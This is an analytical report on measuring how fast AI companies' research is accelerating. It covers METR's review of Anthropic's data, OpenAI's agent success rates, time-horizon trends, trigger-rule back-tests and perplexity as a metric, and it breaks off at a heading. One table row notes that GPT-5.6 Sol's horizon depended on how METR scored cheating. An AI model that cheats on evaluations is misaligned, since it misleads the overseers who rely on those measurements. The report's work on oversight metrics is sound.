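Until an AI company runs such a trial on its own researchers, the best evidence is in company records, which outsiders rarely see. In the autumn of 2026, METR concluded after eleven weeks with Anthropic's data that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. That same autumn, OpenAI published estimates that its agents, working alone, fail at more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two hours or longer. Both can be true, since an agent can speed up a researcher who corrects its mistakes long before it can do the job alone. The two companies' records are harder to reconcile on how fast things are changing.

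### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to their summary, quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of how efficient the company's algorithms had become, training compute by domain, headcount, internal surveys, code output and spending on agents. They also interviewed about 15 key staff, though not on the most sensitive topics. In a few cases Anthropic judged information too sensitive to share with METR. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, METR takes no payment for such work, but the companies give it access to their models and tokens to run them.

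In return for this access, Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the published version. METR could say that Anthropic had removed material and whether a finding depended on it. METR submitted about 100 pages, and Anthropic cut most of the key evidence.

The main result that remained after the cuts uses AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch index, and compares how many points per year the company's models gained before and after October 2025. METR estimated that this rate rose by a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Overall, METR judges that Anthropic now improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. If the time horizon sped up in step with the index, a ratio of 1.9 would shorten a doubling time of 4.3 months to 2.3 months.

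Anthropic's threshold of 2 falls near the middle of both ranges, so the index cannot show whether the company had crossed it. The estimate also varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

The drop to 1.4 changes how to interpret the number, because Anthropic's own scores measure how fast one company improves, while a record that includes its competitors measures how fast the best available model improves. A company that starts behind can improve faster than the leaders for a while without any change in the general pace of research. Suppose the best models gain a steady 14 points a year, and a company that starts five points behind catches up in a year. That company gains 19 points, which is 1.36 times the leaders' gain.

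METR lists further reasons its estimate could be wrong. Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later pace look fast. If a more typical baseline were a quarter higher, the estimate would fall from 1.9 to 1.5. The index also consists mainly of tasks whose results are easy to check, and models may have improved less on other work. On the other hand, the estimate could be too low, because METR saw signs that some growth rates had risen further in recent months and that the index had at times risen less than the models' practical effect.

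### Why unreleased models changed the picture

Anthropic had published lower estimates before METR finished. Mowshowitz recalls that in September, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 (the document a company publishes about a model's tests and risks) put the speed-up at 1.5 or more. The card for Claude Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7. According to Infobae, METR says its estimate was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not yet released.

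The move from 1.7 to 1.9 is small compared with the confidence interval. The new models mattered more for the shape of the curve. Mowshowitz concedes that, going by public models alone, one could argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos Preview, and then continued at the old rate. A one-off jump and a lasting acceleration look the same at first. With a hypothetical baseline of 10 points a year, a company that gains 7 extra points in one jump rises 17 points in the first year, and so does a company that works steadily at 1.7 times the old pace. After two years, the first has risen 27 points and the second 34.

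The later data points come from three unreleased models. The Indian Express reports that they were codenamed Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and that their training ended in July, August to September, and September to October, respectively. Their scores kept climbing at the faster rate after the jump, so Mowshowitz thinks a single jump no longer explains the results. Still, three models over about four months provide little data for distinguishing a faster trend from a second jump.

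Internal models are also harder to date, because an unreleased model has only the date when its training ended or when it was first tested. Dating older models by release and the newest by the end of training would make recent progress look faster. With a gap of two months, 12 months of progress would appear to have taken 10, which by itself gives a ratio of 1.2. All the models therefore need the same kind of date. More frequent releases can also look like faster progress even when the pace is constant, so Epoch AI repeated its fits to public data with values interpolated between record-setting models.

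Anthropic's researchers were using the models that outsiders could not see. Model 2 finished training in July and was still unreleased in early November, so anyone relying on public models was at least three months behind in this case.

### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and thinks that other causes played a large part in late 2025. The 80% applies to the extra pace and not to all of Anthropic's progress. If the old pace is 1 and the present pace 1.9, the extra is 0.9, and AI accounts for 0.72 of it. Without AI's help Anthropic would be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate, and with AI as the only change it would be moving at about 1.7 times. (This 1.7 matches the figure in the Haiku 5.5 system card only by coincidence, because the card's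 figure covers the whole acceleration.)

The reasoning that remains public mostly rules out alternative explanations. According to Rodriguez's summary, a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but none of them explains why it lasted. This argument is weaker if the list of alternatives is incomplete. METR had the data to check several alternatives, including headcount and the efficiency of algorithms, but Anthropic redacted most of the analysis.

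Interviews and surveys were consistent with AI having doubled the pace of research, although METR found the surveys hard to interpret. Staff told the evaluators that AI mainly assists human researchers and rarely makes research contributions on its own. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in a post reprinted by ETV Bharat that AI is speeding up the company's research but that "it's hard to say exactly how much".

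The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of Anthropic's acceleration, according to the technology writer Ramez Naam in *The Real World vs the Graphs*. Naam adds that much of the acceleration came from Anthropic catching up with the leading companies, which fits the lower ratio of 1.4. Imas and Garicano leave open how much of the gain came from AI, so their finding does not directly contradict METR's 80%. METR's exclusion of training compute does not refute their finding, because a company can also spend money on experiments, data and staff.

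Spending and AI's contribution are also hard to separate in principle, because AI labour runs on computing power, which costs money. At OpenAI, the median researcher's use of agents cost $2,400 a day in October at the prices the company charges customers, or $600,000 over a year of 250 working days. An economist adding up inputs would record this as higher spending, while an evaluator asking who does the work would record it as automated research. Part (b) of Anthropic's threshold excludes growth in computing power and includes automation, but does not specify how to classify computing power that runs research agents.

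For now, outsiders have to weigh METR's judgement without most of the evidence. One point in its favour is that the finding went against METR's expectations. It had thought a large acceleration unlikely because research has diminishing returns and depends on growing compute. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, had forecast a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. On the other hand, Anthropic chose what to share, and METR says many of the redacted items had several plausible interpretations. Researchers on both sides were unsure how to fit the items together.

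McCandlish defends the redactions because the details are commercially sensitive and because explaining what drives the speed-up could show other companies how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. The second reason is a problem for anyone who wants to verify an acceleration threshold, because better evidence of what caused a speed-up gives companies more reason to hide it. KSL reports that METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

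A separate arrangement may narrow the gap. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in mid-October, six METR employees received company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They do not have access to model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto their findings on risks, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can publicly object to these without revealing what they cover.

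### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI's measure is closer to the time horizon. The company estimates how long a person would have taken to do each research task given to an agent, and how often the agents succeed without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. The table below combines figures from OpenAI's summary, the Russian news article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The broad categories cover August to October and overlap with the specific tasks.

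| Work | Type of entry | Agents' estimated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | Specific task | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | Specific task | 72% |
| Communication | Broad category | 69% |
| Analysis | Broad category | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | Broad category | 43% |
| Launching training runs | Specific task | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | Specific task | 29% |
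| Writing code for the systems that run finished models | Specific task | 25% |

Agents do worst on the engineering that METR's suite is supposed to represent. Because success rates vary so widely between kinds of task, the average also depends on which tasks researchers delegate. Suppose agents always succeed at 79% of monitoring tasks and 25% of the hardest coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 10% to 30% of the delegated work, and the hardest coding makes up the rest, overall success rises from 30% to 41% with no improvement in the models. OpenAI warns that a shift like this may explain part of the rise since March. Researchers may just as plausibly delegate harder and vaguer tasks as they come to trust the agents, which would lower the success rate and hide real progress.

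Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher per calendar day in October, up from 0.5 in May. The heaviest tenth of users spent about $23,000 a day at list prices, twice as much as in September. These figures, however, measure input. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that the number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but both the use of coding agents and the supply of compute had increased by then, so OpenAI's count cannot show which was responsible. In the company's September data, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed a person to step in.

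OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30% of its compute. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the full team without them, the headcount answer implies a rough uplift of 1/0.6, or about 1.7 times, per person. Under Cotra's assumption that labour and experiment compute matter equally, the compute answer implies an uplift of 1/0.7, or about 1.4 times. Both are far below the four to nine times that she thinks a doubling of overall progress requires, and even further below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in informal polls. The trade was hypothetical, and a team that loses 40% of its people may lose less than 40% of its output, which would make the implied uplift smaller.

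The agents seem to help more by carrying out ideas than by having them. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes interviews with researchers about two models. Those who work on the first stage of training credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on the same day as the data, they said they developed some ideas in conversation with the Codex agent. One said that his idea began to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. In another internal poll, 27 of 28 researchers preferred the newest internal model to a mid-career human engineer using a model from 2024.

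### Whether real horizons are only minutes long

When Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Argon, it published a chart of success by task length similar to OpenAI's, but the chart covers only one period. Naam uses both companies' data to argue that the well-known charts of AI task length mislead. By his reading, agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and about 16 minutes at OpenAI. He then estimates the 80% horizons METR's method would give for the same companies' models from their scores on the Epoch index, assuming that the horizon doubles with every five points. The estimates are 33 times longer than the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times longer than the one in Google's. He also argues that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the benchmark trend predicts.

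The second claim matters far more than the first for a rate trigger, because a constant gap of any size does not change the doubling time. Naam acknowledges that even a 100-fold gap is only about seven doublings.

Most of the 33-fold gap has a known explanation. METR's figures, which work out to 8.8 hours (33 times 16 minutes) and 6.2 hours (41 times nine minutes), are for skilled outsiders, who took 5 to 18 times as long as insiders in METR's small comparison. If OpenAI's estimates describe its own researchers, who know their code well, this difference shrinks a 33-fold gap to between 1.8 and 6.6. Naam argues that it doesn't fully explain the gap. He thinks outsiders take at most about ten times as long as experts, which would leave a factor of 3.3.

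The numerator of the ratio is uncertain because nobody measured it. It depends on a conversion from index points that METR had calibrated on earlier models. For Claude Mythos Preview, the conversion from Anthropic's index predicted an 80% horizon of 5.5 hours, but the chart that Naam reproduces shows a measurement of about four. Dividing four hours by OpenAI's 16 minutes gives a ratio of 15, less than half of 33. That is probably too low for the newest models, which have presumably passed Mythos Preview. Naam also shows an estimate of 30 to 40 hours by Benjamin Todd, founder of the career advice group 80,000 Hours. Dividing that estimate by 16 minutes would give a ratio of more than 100, but Naam's ratios cannot be based on it, and it appears to be a horizon at 50% success rather than 80%.

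Researchers sometimes give an agent a task that is ambiguous or has no solution, which lowers its measured success rate. METR checks its tasks for such faults. The 80% horizon is very sensitive to them. If one request in ten is impossible, an agent needs to succeed on 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. For an agent whose log-odds of success fall by 0.46 with each doubling of task length, the 89% point comes 1.5 doublings earlier than the 80% point. The impossible requests would cut the measured 80% horizon to about a third of its proper length, but the 50% horizon only to about 70%. Naam raised OpenAI's figure to 16 minutes to allow for bad requests and faulty tools, and he says the uncertainty in this correction changes none of his main conclusions.

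His claim about growth can be checked roughly against OpenAI's four percentages. The middles of the two bands, in the logarithmic sense, are 2.8 and 5.7 hours, which are one doubling apart. In March the log-odds of success were −1.21 in the shorter band and −1.90 in the longer one, a fall of 0.69 per doubling. In October they were −0.16 and −0.62, a fall of 0.46. Extending these lines to 50% and 80% success gives:

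| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Growth in doublings | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 133 minutes | 1.4 | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 0.4 | 19 months |

The October value for the 80% horizon happens to match Naam's, although this calculation includes none of his corrections. The table supports him on the 80% horizon. If METR's horizons had doubled every 3.6 to 4.3 months in the same period, the gap would have grown two- to threefold at 80% but only by a fifth to a half at 50%.

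The two rows differ because agents gained most on the longer tasks, which flattened the curve and held back the 80% horizon, the same effect that Kwa described in METR's own fits. The 80% row is also sensitive to small changes in the data. If success on the longer tasks in October had been 33% instead of 35%, the 80% horizon would have been 24 minutes instead of 16, and its doubling time under eight months instead of 19. The doubling time of the 50% horizon would barely have changed. A different mix of tasks could easily shift success in one band by two points, and the fitted lines are extrapolated far below the two-hour tasks they are based on.

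OpenAI's records therefore put horizons on real research well below those on benchmarks, and suggest that the real ones double somewhat more slowly. The records don't establish that progress on real research has nearly stopped at 80% reliability. Google's nine-minute figure covers only one period, so it can't be used to calculate a growth rate.

Naam's call for more disclosure is easier to accept. He mostly leaves Anthropic out of his comparison because it has not released task data as detailed as OpenAI's. If Anthropic published success rates by task length for the same months as its index, AECI, readers could check whether progress on its researchers' real tasks sped up when the index did.

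### Whether the public horizon trend showed the acceleration

The closest public match to METR's baseline of March 2024 to October 2025 is the horizon trend for models released since 2024, which doubled every 89 days on TH1.1 and every 109 days on TH1. If the acceleration had spread to the best public models, the horizon should have been growing 1.9 times as fast since the autumn of 2025. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 320 minutes on TH1.1 in November 2025, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about 283 days later. The expected horizon for Astra would then be:

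| Baseline doubling time | At the old pace | At 1.9 times the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 48 hours | 351 hours |
| 109 days | 32 hours | 163 hours |

The reported horizon of about 40 hours, or a working week, lies between the two forecasts that assume an unchanged pace. It is at most a quarter of what an acceleration like Anthropic's would have produced. Opus 4.5's horizon, the starting point for the forecasts, is uncertain by about a factor of two, and the 40-hour figure comes from a different suite. But even if Opus 4.5's true horizon had been half as long, the lower accelerated forecast would still be about 80 hours. The public Epoch index is also consistent with an unchanged pace, having risen at a nearly constant rate between the autumn of 2024 and the summer of 2026.

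One possible reason is that Anthropic accelerated but the industry as a whole did not. OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index fits this explanation. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач*, the company's leading models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch's 14 for the public frontier since late 2024. The ratio is 1.17, although the two figures cover different models and periods. If Anthropic had been behind and was catching up, its own line would have steepened while the line through the best public models stayed nearly straight.

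The acceleration could also have occurred in models that METR's public chart leaves out. Astra is the newest public model with a reported horizon in this comparison, and Anthropic's Models 3 and 4 finished training around the time of Astra's release or later. A third possibility is that an index point no longer corresponds to the same fraction of a doubling as in 2025, so the index can speed up while the horizon does not. METR could test all three explanations by running Anthropic's unreleased models and its older ones on TH2. If the unreleased models' horizons were far above the public trend, the public chart would have been late to show the acceleration. If they were on the trend, either Anthropic had been catching up or the relationship between the index and the horizon had changed, and the older models' horizons would help show which.

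## How trigger rules based on the doubling time would have behaved

Anthropic's acceleration had not shown up in the public horizon trend by November 2026. METR has published enough horizons to test how different trigger rules would have behaved over the past few years. The back-tests and error estimates below are new calculations from METR's figures, not results that METR reported.

### Twice the long-run pace

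Anthropic's twofold condition translates most directly into a rule that fires when the horizon has grown at least twice as fast since 2024 as it has since 2019. On the doubling times that METR published in January 2026, the rule does not fire on TH1 (195.8 / 108.9 = 1.80) but fires on TH1.1 (196.5 / 88.6 = 2.22). The threshold is about 3.7 doublings a year, and the pace since 2024 is 3.4 on TH1 and 4.1 on TH1.1. METR gave no confidence interval for the trend since 2024. Its interval for TH1.1 since 2023 implies a standard error of about 0.3 doublings a year, and the shorter period should have a larger one, so neither suite shows clearly whether the pace is above or below the threshold.

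The baseline in this rule includes the fast recent models, which makes the ratio too small. A cleaner baseline would stop before 2024. METR's tables allow a rough version, which runs from GPT-2's two seconds in February 2019 to one of the two GPT-4 models of 2023:

| Baseline | TH1 doubling time | Ratio on TH1 | TH1.1 doubling time | Ratio on TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All leading models since 2019 | 196 days | 1.80 | 197 days | 2.22 |
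| GPT-2 to GPT-4 of March 2023 | 203 days | 1.86 | 222 days | 2.50 |
| GPT-2 to GPT-4 of November 2023 | 216 days | 1.98 | 256 days | 2.88 |

The cleaner baseline raises every ratio but changes neither result. It is a line through two points, one of which is GPT-2, so it depends heavily on GPT-2's horizon. If that horizon was half a second instead of two seconds, the ratio of 2.50 falls to 1.93 and the rule no longer fires. Kwa is right that GPT-2's exact horizon hardly matters to a trend of six years or more.

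Analysts also chose 2024 as the starting year after seeing the curve bend, which makes a high ratio more likely. A rule comparing the pace since 2023 with the pace since 2019 would have given 1.2 on TH1 and 1.5 on TH1.1. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, refitted METR's data in October and found a doubling every 129 days since 2023, so that ratio was still 1.5. A policy would have to fix the window in advance.

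Where the rule fired, it would have done so in January 2026 because of the faster growth in task length that began in 2024, which probably came from reasoning models rather than faster AI research. With the faster pace of 89 to 109 days as the new baseline, the rule would next fire at a doubling time of 44 to 54 days. GPT-6 Astra's reported task length of one working week, compared with Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes, implies a doubling time of about 97 days, which would not trigger the rule.

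### Comparing each leader with the one before

A company that wanted a faster response could look only at the newest leading model and its predecessor, and fire when the implied doubling time drops below 98 days, half of the long-run figure. On TH1.1, with Opus 4.6 at its corrected 12 hours, the result is:

| New leader | Previous leader | Days between releases | Growth in doublings | Implied doubling time | Rule |
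|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 1.0 | 50 days | Fires |
| GPT-5 | o3 | 113 | 0.8 | 137 days | Silent |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5 | 109 | 0.6 | 188 days | Silent |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 73 | 1.2 | 62 days | Fires |

GPT-5.2 came out between the last two models, but using it as the predecessor gives a similar doubling time, about two months. METR first published a time horizon of 14 hours 30 minutes for Opus 4.6, which would have implied a doubling time of 51 days. The March correction changed the doubling time by 11 days, though the models themselves had not changed.

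This rule mostly measures noise. If each horizon has an error of half a doubling, the difference between two horizons has an error of about 0.7 of a doubling, while the long-run trend adds only 0.4 of a doubling in 73 days.

### How long a real acceleration takes to show

More models reduce the noise, but collecting them takes time. Suppose six leading models come out at even intervals over a year, and each measured horizon has an independent error with a standard deviation of half a doubling. That is realistic for TH1.1. METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 170 to 729 minutes, or 2.1 doublings, and such an interval is about four standard deviations wide. The standard error of the fitted slope is then

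standard error = 0.5 / √(sum of squared distances from the middle of the window)

If six models are released at 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 year, the squared deviations of their release dates from the mean date sum to 0.7, and the standard error of the estimated growth rate is 0.6 doublings a year. If the same six models are released within six months, the standard error is 1.2. Shortening the doubling time from seven months to 3.5 raises the growth rate from 1.7 to 3.4 doublings a year, so the rule has to detect a difference of 1.7.

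Where the company sets the firing line decides which mistakes it makes. A line at 3.5 months misses a true doubling of the pace half of the time, because half of the estimates fall on the slow side. A line midway between the two paces, at a doubling time of about 4.7 months, balances the errors:

| Window for six models | Standard error (doublings a year) | False alarm if the pace is unchanged | Miss if the pace has doubled |
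|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.2 | 24% | 24% |
| 12 months | 0.6 | 8% | 8% |
| 18 months | 0.4 | 2% | 2% |

These are the odds for a single check with a perfectly known baseline. A company that repeated the check after every new model would be more likely to get a false alarm.

The table also assumes that the pace had already doubled when the window opened. If it doubles partway through, the older models in the window lower the slope. With the twelve-month window, the expected doubling time falls from 7 months to 5.8 after three months at the new pace, 4.7 after six, 3.9 after nine and 3.5 after a full year. The midway rule would therefore have about an even chance of firing after six months. METR needs another week or two for an evaluation, and Anthropic held back Model 2 for three months or more. With these delays, the alarm would come nine or ten months after research sped up. By then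 the company would have made progress that would have taken more than a year and a half at the old rate.

A shared error that lengthens every model's horizon by the same factor doesn't change the slope. If such errors made up three quarters of the variance, the standard error would halve, to 0.3 over twelve months and 0.6 over six. Other shared errors grow with task length, and these bias the slope no matter how many models METR adds. If the human times for the longest tasks were half what they should be, and the leading models moved from accurately timed tasks to these within a year, the slope would be off by one doubling a year.

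METR's published interval suggests that the errors that tilt the trend matter. With eight to eleven models spread evenly from March 2023 to November 2025, independent errors of half a doubling per model would give the slope a standard error of about 0.2 doublings per year. METR's resampling of tasks, which includes shared errors, gives about 0.3.

A faster baseline makes a doubling of the pace easier to detect, which partly offsets all this. Cutting the doubling time from 3.5 months to 1.75 adds 3.4 doublings a year, so six months of data would separate the two paces as well as twelve months do for the slower pair. But this holds only if the errors stay the same size. METR's interval for Opus 4.6, from 5 to 66 hours, implies a standard deviation of nearly one doubling.

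### Hours as a warning level

A level rule does not use the slope. In its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR came close to using the horizon this way. It estimated the model's 50% horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range from 75 to 350 minutes, and judged the model a low-risk incremental improvement with respect to automated AI research. METR also considered manually scored tasks, other benchmarks, its staff's impressions, and whether OpenAI had changed the model's architecture or training incentives in a way that mattered for risk.

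METR made its conclusion about further development conditional on trends holding. Less than six months later, it reported a horizon of at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. At the TH1 pace since 2024, METR's earlier estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes would have grown to only about 8 hours in that time, so the trend seems to have broken. But the top of METR's range, 5 hours 50 minutes, would have grown to 17 hours, which would mean the trend held. This wide starting range makes METR's conclusion hard to prove wrong.

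Levels set in hours would have had this record:

| Level | First leading model to pass it | What makes the date uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Its interval on TH1.1 starts at 2 hours 50 minutes |
| 8 hours | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Barry's correction for noisy human times gives 7 hours 38 minutes |
| 16 hours | Claude Mythos Preview, published in May 2026 | The suite cannot measure reliably above this level |
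| 40 hours | GPT-6 Astra, reported in November 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol had already reached 11, 71 or more than 270 hours in June, depending on how METR scored cheating |

A level rule is less sensitive to errors than the rate rules are. At 131 days per doubling, an error of half a doubling in task length moves the crossing date by about two months. GPT-5 would have crossed a level of 3 hours in August 2025 on TH1.1, and Opus 4.5 would have crossed it on TH1 that November, three and a half months later. The weakness of a level rule is that nobody has shown what becomes dangerous at any of these lengths. Opus 4.6 passed 8 hours, and six months later Anthropic still put its acceleration below a factor of two.

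### Twenty-eight weeks without a measurement

METR posted its notice about the 16-hour ceiling on 8 May 2026, and Kinniment and colleagues presented the new results on 20 November. For those 196 days, METR's public chart could not show where the best models stood. At the reported doubling time of 3.6 months, the horizon would have more than tripled over that period.

The acceleration became an issue during these months. METR's evaluators thought the models of mid-July might already have crossed Anthropic's threshold, and Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. A company relying on the chart alone would have received its next reading ten days after that announcement. METR had anticipated this problem in its January post, which warned that the new suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do.

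A policy therefore needs to say what happens when the doubling time can't be measured. If the rule doesn't trigger without a measurement, a company can go through its fastest progress without triggering it. If a missing measurement does trigger the rule, it would have triggered on 8 May 2026, about two months before the models that METR suspected of crossing the threshold. That warning would have been useful, but only by luck, because reaching the measurement ceiling shows only that models have outgrown the tasks. The same rule would also penalise a company whenever METR was slow to write new tasks.

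### Unreleased models and training on similar tasks

METR publishes a model's time horizon once the model is public and METR is confident in the estimate. If companies always released their models three months after training, this would delay the public trend by three months without changing its slope. A growing delay reduces the slope. If the gap between the end of training and release grew from one month to four over a year, the models released that year would reflect only nine months of internal progress, and a 1.9-fold acceleration would look like a 1.4-fold one. If companies held models back for more safety testing, the public trend would look slower during the period when they were most worried.

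Training can push the measured pace in the other direction. METR keeps most of its tasks unpublished so that nobody can train on them, as Marcus explains in *The latest AI scaling graph*, but a company can train for the skills they test without having the tasks. *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* (Dwarkesh, 2025) describes a supply chain of companies that build training environments for particular skills, and quotes the AI researcher Beren Millidge on the billions of dollars spent paying experts to write questions and example answers.

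A modest gain in skill on tasks like METR's would be enough to trigger a rate rule. If the baseline doubling time is seven months, a false alarm takes 1.7 extra doublings in a year. Each doubling of task length on METR's suite lowers the log-odds of success by about 0.6, so 1.7 doublings correspond to a rise of 1.0 in the log-odds, enough to lift success on a task from 50% to 74%. A company might achieve that by buying many more environments resembling METR's tasks, without making its researchers any faster. The extra skill would be real, and some of it would help with research engineering, but it would not be evidence that AI progress had started to speed up further progress.

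### OpenAI's proposal to track perplexity

On 22 November 2026, two days after METR's update, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a very different measure. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* argues for tracking how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. The date comes from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

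The measure is the average surprise per token on text the model has not trained on:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × sum of ln(probability the model gave to each actual next token)

Here *N* is the number of tokens, and lower is better. OpenAI reports about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4 on its main test set, which comes from its internal code. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual for training loss, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct next token a probability of 37%, and GPT-4 gave it 40%. Pachocki writes that a model at about 0.76, or 47%, began to solve open mathematics problems that OpenAI had been posing for more than a year. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

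He proposes a level rule, under which developers would agree not to go below a certain log-perplexity until they reach a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI can measure log-perplexity on an unreleased model, and the test doesn't run out of hard tasks, so the rule addresses two of the horizon's worst failures in 2026.

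Perplexity, though, would have failed in 2024 as a measure of the pace of AI progress. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining scores barely differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over the same period the horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to about six hours, nearly seven doublings. Pachocki acknowledges that training models to reason step by step does not lower perplexity, so the measure did not capture most of what improved models in those years.

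In 2026 the two measures disagreed in the opposite direction. OpenAI's losses fell much faster, while the public horizon trend kept roughly its earlier pace. A rule triggered by a faster fall in losses would have fired. But Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investment in research and computing power, and only in smaller part to automation. By that account, the acceleration would not satisfy part (b) of Anthropic's test. He adds that AI has already made meaningful design contributions to the most recent models, and that a sudden run of pretraining discoveries could come as soon as 2027.

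The scale has a problem similar to that of unequal doublings, because no model can predict text perfectly and nobody knows the lowest possible score. If it is 0.6, GPT-4 was 0.31 above it and the model at 0.76 is 0.16 above it, so OpenAI has removed about half of the avoidable loss. If it is 0.3, OpenAI has removed only about a quarter. Near the lowest possible score, smaller drops in the score would correspond to larger gains in ability, so a rule based on the rate of decline would stop triggering just when progress mattered most.

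Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because companies divide text into tokens of different sizes, and longer tokens are usually harder to guess. A loss of 0.8 per token equals 0.29 bits per byte if tokens average four bytes, and 0.23 if they average five. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting bits per byte for this reason. His company's MAI-2 Base scored 0.819, close to the score of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol, but the comparison is fair only because Microsoft uses OpenAI's tokenizer and OpenAI let it use the test set. Mowshowitz reports a worry that the tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o may have distorted OpenAI's own curve, and that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is an artifact of the measurement.

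Cotra welcomed perplexity as a natural quantity to limit. Other companies would have to publish their own perplexity figures, and Mowshowitz thinks securities law may keep Anthropic from doing so until its post-listing quiet period ends on 14 December. For now, outsiders have one company's curve, measured on a private test set they can't run themselves.

### Measures based on research output

METR has also looked for a way to measure the speed of research directly. In April, METR (2026) pointed to the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, because it resembles real AI research and makes it possible to compare agents' contributions with people's over time. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, contributors have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes since May 2024, through 82 successive improvements.

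In July, METR (2026) used the contest to define an expenditure horizon. It plotted improvement against money spent, including staff, computing power and AI use, for people and for agents. The expenditure horizon is the budget at which the two curves cross. Agents achieve more improvement than people for the same money below that budget, and less above it.

METR estimated that a 1% speed-up takes people about 16 hours, most of it spent on ideas that fail, which costs roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. It then gave six AI models the record-holding code of March 2026 and up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 produced no confirmed speed-up, GPT-5.5 gained about 1%, and Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5%. A person would have gained about 4% for $10,000. The models' expenditure horizons were between zero and $3,300.

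This measure is more relevant here than the time horizon, since its unit is an improvement in training a model and it includes the cost of AI labour. It can't yet support a trigger rule based on doubling time, because growth from zero has no doubling time and only two models scored well above zero. The contest is also a single small problem that people have already optimised 33-fold, so the remaining improvements may be unusually hard to find. An agent might do much better on a new research problem.

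The measures would have given a policy very different histories:

| Measure | Around 2024 | In 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's horizon, public models | 1.8 to 2.2 times the long-run pace | No clear change |
| Epoch Capabilities Index, public models | 1.85 times the earlier pace | No clear change |
| Anthropic's internal index | Part of the baseline | 1.9 times the earlier pace |
| OpenAI's log-perplexity | Little progress | Steep acceleration |
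| Expenditure horizon | Not yet measured | First results above zero |

Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that such disagreement is unavoidable because AI ability has no equivalent of the Celsius scale, on which every degree is the same increase in temperature. If he is right, choosing another clock would change which accelerations a policy misses, and a company could choose the clock that suits it.

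### The case for keeping the horizon

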